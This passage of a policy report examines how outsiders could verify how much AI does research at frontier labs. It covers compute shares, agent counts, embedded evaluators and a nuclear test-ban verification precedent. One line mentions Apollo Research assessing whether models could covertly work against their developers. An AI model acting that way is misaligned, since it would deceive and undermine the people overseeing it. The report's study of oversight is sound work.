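Another possible measure is the share of a company's compute that its research agents use. Anthropic hasn't published this share, but it has published related figures. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in one week in July, safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12% of the compute for the AI-driven part. To calculate the second figure, Anthropic must have separated AI-driven research from the rest, so it could presumably publish the agents' share too. An outsider would need job records or rechecked requests to confirm it, because a power meter can't distinguish an agent doing research from a chatbot answering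 customers. Even an accurate figure would be a poor measure of results, because wasteful agents would raise it and a more efficient model would lower it without doing less research.

Agents are easier to count. About 30,000 were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic also analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If both figures cover the same agents, each made a decision about every 80 seconds, and an auditor with the logs could check whether that was plausible. All the agents' actions pass through a monitoring system before they take effect, so the records should exist. But the count omits agents on other platforms, and a company could raise it by splitting one agent's job among ten. An agent that fixes typing errors also counts the same as one that designs a new training method.

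Independent tests of research ability need less access, at least for released models. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later, so the test can no longer separate the best models. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up work inside a company. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the same doubt, and proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how spending is split between labour and capital. A model might pass every test and still do little research because its developer doesn't trust it or has too few chips to run its experiments.

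The most capable models may also be unavailable to outside testers. METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, compared with 1.7-fold in one of Anthropic's published model reports. METR's estimate was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed measuring progress in the models themselves, with perplexity as a shared measure for pacing. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen. On OpenAI's main test, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and is now below 0.8. An auditor with access to a model could repeat this test on fresh text without learning how the company does its research. However, Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores depend on how a developer divides text into tokens,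 which makes companies hard to compare. The measure also leaves out everything after the main training run. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

### Who may look inside

Most of these checks need access to internal records. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says these evaluators will monitor key metrics such as those it reports, which would include the automation index.

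Six METR employees started at Anthropic in October. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or, usually, the design of the models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic can't block what they publish but can make them remove information in narrow categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified.

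METR's report on acceleration, published on 5 November, came from a separate project that began earlier. It shows how much redactions can matter even when evaluators reach their own conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. A rival government would have to decide whether to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

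OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models.

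None of these assignments covers the share of research that AI does. Mowshowitz also argues that the access is much less than Altman pledged, partly because the evaluators can't read Slack. Without Slack or similar records, they couldn't reconstruct an index like Anthropic's. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if developers give their findings little weight.

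The White House accord, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September, could in principle extend outside checks to companies that haven't invited evaluators. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). But the accord is voluntary, and an auditor who checks safety controls needn't measure how much research AI does. OpenAI says its four agreements meet its commitments under the accord. As of early December 2026, no embedded evaluator or auditor under the accord appeared to have published a check of the 26% figure or of a comparable figure at another company.

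## Nuclear test limits as a precedent for verifying an approximate number

Governments have argued before about whether a roughly measured number is good enough for a treaty. On 3 July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is about the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13 kilotons.

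For most of the next 16 years, American officials had to estimate the yields of Soviet tests from vibrations that reached seismometers thousands of kilometres away. Both countries considered themselves bound by the limit, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty, partly because of doubts that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

### From a vibration to a yield

Analysts could easily detect a 150-kiloton explosion and tell it from an earthquake. The conference paper *Seismic methods for verifying test ban treaties* says that estimating the yield was the contentious step. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress, explains how analysts did it:

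1. They measured the size of the seismic wave at several stations, adjusted for distance and averaged the results. This gave a magnitude, which is a logarithmic measure of the wave's size.
2. They corrected the magnitude for the geology of the test site.
3. They converted it into a yield, using a formula fitted to explosions whose yields they knew.

The formula has the form:

magnitude = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(yield) + correction for the test site

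The constants *a* and *b* depend on the type of wave, and the US government kept its own values secret. One published formula for the Nevada test site, which covers one type of wave and includes a small extra term, gives a magnitude of 6.00 for 150 kilotons and 6.22 for 300 kilotons. Doubling the yield adds only about 0.2 to the magnitude, so a small error in magnitude becomes a large error in yield. Magnitude readings from individual stations typically varied by 0.10 to 0.15, even after analysts corrected for the ground under each station.

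Officials usually described the error for Soviet tests as a factor of two. This meant that in 95 cases out of 100, the true yield was between half and twice the estimate. A test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore have been anywhere from 75 to 300.

### Why Soviet tests looked too large

The formula came from American tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The main Soviet site, in eastern Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold rock that transmits waves well. An explosion there produced a larger magnitude than an identical one in Nevada, so analysts who ignored the difference overestimated the yield of Soviet tests. If the rock added 0.2 to the magnitude, the published formula would give a yield of about 280 kilotons for a 150-kiloton test.

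Seismologists could study this bias without relying on Soviet data. For example, they had measured unusually high heat flow in the western United States and found that seismic waves lost much of their high-frequency energy under Nevada. American analysts revised their conversion formulas several times over two decades as they learned more.

The accusations continued anyway. In March 1987, the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were "a likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. But the same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. If a country tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about half the estimates will be higher. All the estimates for both countries were within the range expected if neither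 had cheated.

A random error of a factor of two also hides cheating less well than it might seem to, because nobody can predict whether the next estimate will be too high or too low. If a country carried out ten tests of 200 kilotons each, any one of them might measure below 150, but the average of the ten estimates would be between about 160 and 250 kilotons 95% of the time. Averaging doesn't remove a bias, which pushes every estimate in the same direction. To correct for bias, the verifier needs to calibrate the site with explosions of known yield.

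### A cable beside the explosion

From 1983, the Reagan administration pressed for a more intrusive method called CORRTEX. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, describes it as the alternative to distant seismometers, which the administration considered too inaccurate. Workers drill a second hole beside the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable. Instruments at the surface record how quickly the working part of the cable shortens, and analysts calculate the yield from this speed and the properties of the rock.

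The administration put the method's error at a factor of 1.3 for Soviet tests above 50 kilotons. But the method needs advance notice and foreign staff at the site for every test, and it can't detect secret tests. The Office of Technology Assessment thought seismology could become about as accurate without a permanent foreign presence. Combining three independent estimates, each accurate to a factor of two, would reduce the random error to a factor of 1.5, and calibrating the site would reduce the total error further.

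| Method | Error (95% of cases) | True yield if the estimate is 150 kilotons | Soviet cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant seismometers, as used in the 1980s | Factor of 2 | 75–300 | None |
| Distant seismometers, using several types of wave | About 1.5 | 100–225 | None |
| The same, after calibration | About 1.3 | 115–195 | A few explosions of known yield, and tests only in known geology |
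| CORRTEX | 1.3 | 115–195 | Foreign staff at every test |

Given these figures, the cable was most useful for calibrating the seismometers. In December 1987, the Soviet Union agreed to let the Americans use the cable for one or two explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, teams from both countries measured one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan. American seismologists could then compare their distant readings with a yield that an American team had measured at the Soviet site.

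The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment's success with getting the treaty ratified. A new verification protocol provided for both of the rival methods, seismic monitoring and measurements like CORRTEX, when a test's planned yield was above 50 kilotons. The two countries would also exchange data, and the Arms Control Association lists on-site inspections as another part of the system.

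The Senate consented unanimously to the treaty on 25 September 1990, ending what van der Vink and Paine call a nearly decade-long debate. The treaty entered into force on 11 December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October, so the Americans never used their new rights on a Soviet explosion. The best evidence that rivals could make the intrusive method work is therefore the 1988 experiment, which both sides wanted to succeed.

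### Three inspections or seven

An earlier negotiation shows that better instruments might not have been enough. In early 1963, the two countries discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

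An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence policy, argued in 2026 that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, not the results of technical calculations. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

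The article applies this history to a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare any training run above a certain amount of compute in advance and let the other monitor it. The agreement wouldn't cap training, but it would reduce the risk of a surprise. That would appeal to both governments only if neither expected a small lead to become permanent.

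Its main claim is that solving one verification problem can make another worse. AI tools that help a verifier find a forbidden run in monitoring data could also extract secrets from the same data. A series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a record of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, and could store the data to analyse again years later with better AI.

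How much this weakens the argument that totals are safe to share depends on how often the prover reports them. A yearly FLOP figure is one number, while a power meter that takes two readings a second, the minimum for tracking the rhythm of training, produces 63 million a year. A sealed device on the meter could report only whether it found a violation, but the inspected country would need a way to confirm that the device sent out nothing else. War on the Rocks calls this property "filterability" and concedes that nobody knows whether it can be achieved against a state.

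The claim is plausible, but the article supports it only by argument and gives no case in which shared compute data exposed a secret. Nuclear testing does offer a parallel. Scientists can also measure an explosion's yield by analysing its radioactive by-products, but the Office of Technology Assessment notes that this requires access to the test site and possibly information about the weapon's design. The 1990 protocol relied on the shock wave and seismic waves instead.

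### How far the comparison holds

A nuclear explosion releases its energy in an instant and produces a signal that crosses borders. A group of seismometers in Norway clearly recorded a Soviet test of only 0.25 kilotons from 3,800 kilometres away. Training takes weeks and sends out no comparable signal, so a verifier has to add up the computation over time. An operator can also pause a run, move it to another site or divide it among several data centres that train one model together. A weapons tester can't divide an explosion in the same way, because two tests of 150 kilotons wouldn't show whether a 300-kiloton weapon worked.

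Test-ban negotiators had to consider grouped explosions. A companion treaty from 1976 allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as excavation, but limited each explosion to 150 kilotons and each group to 1,500 kilotons. Adding up related training jobs is harder, because the verifier first has to work out which ones belong together.

Soviet officials also had less control over the sources of error than an AI developer has. They couldn't change the geology of Kazakhstan. They could have muffled a small test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which can weaken the low-frequency signal about 70-fold, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered this impractical above 10 kilotons. An AI developer controls much of what makes its training compute hard to measure, such as the number format and the amount of recomputation, so a verifier can't assume that these errors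 are random and will average out.

Calibration would still help. A verifier could watch a training run of known size and record the power and chip-hours it used. But the calibration would soon be out of date, because developers change their chips and software far faster than a test site's geology changes.

A verifier of training compute would also have fewer cases to average. The United States could look for a pattern in more than 200 Soviet tests, whereas a developer might do only a few very large training runs a year. One explosion slightly above the limit might matter little to the military balance, but a single forbidden run could produce the model the treaty was meant to prevent.

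Even so, measurement error alone doesn't rule out a treaty. Epoch AI's estimates of data-centre power are within a factor of 1.4 in about 80% of cases. If their errors follow the same kind of distribution as the seismic ones, the estimates are within a factor of about 1.7 in 95% of cases, slightly better than routine American estimates of Soviet yields in the 1980s. But these figures are for the power capacity of known buildings, and measuring that is only one step towards estimating training compute.

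If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a twofold difference in training compute is equivalent to about seven and a half months of algorithmic progress. An error of that size could be acceptable in an agreement meant to slow development by several years, but not in one that set its cap just below a dangerous capability.

Lower limits were harder to verify for nuclear tests too. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the United States could reliably detect and identify Soviet tests above 10 kilotons from outside the country. For tests from 1 or 2 kilotons up to 10, it would need seismic stations inside the Soviet Union and strict rules against muffling explosions. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, analysts might detect a muffled explosion but couldn't confidently distinguish it from small earthquakes and mining blasts.

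The report therefore suggested starting with a limit of 10 kilotons, building a monitoring network good enough to verify a lower one, and reducing the limit as experience grew. An AI agreement could similarly start with a high cap on training compute. But nuclear negotiators could have waited until the network was ready before lowering the limit, whereas better algorithms would put pressure on governments to lower a compute cap whether or not the verifiers were ready.

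### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have not agreed to limit any quantity of AI. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are nearly identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence". The governments scheduled the next exchange for November.

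On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, a week later, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

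Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. As of early December, there appeared to be no public record of a separate session of the dialogue.

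The public accounts also don't mention verification, although the two sides may have discussed it privately. The military pledge would be especially hard to check with the methods used for compute, because a power meter can't show whether an officer approved an attack. Neither government is likely to let the other examine the records that could show this.

The incident channel could work without outside verification, since each government would report its own incidents, but it would still need a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo says that both countries would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

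Competition over chips may also make China less willing to share data about its computing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the move. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
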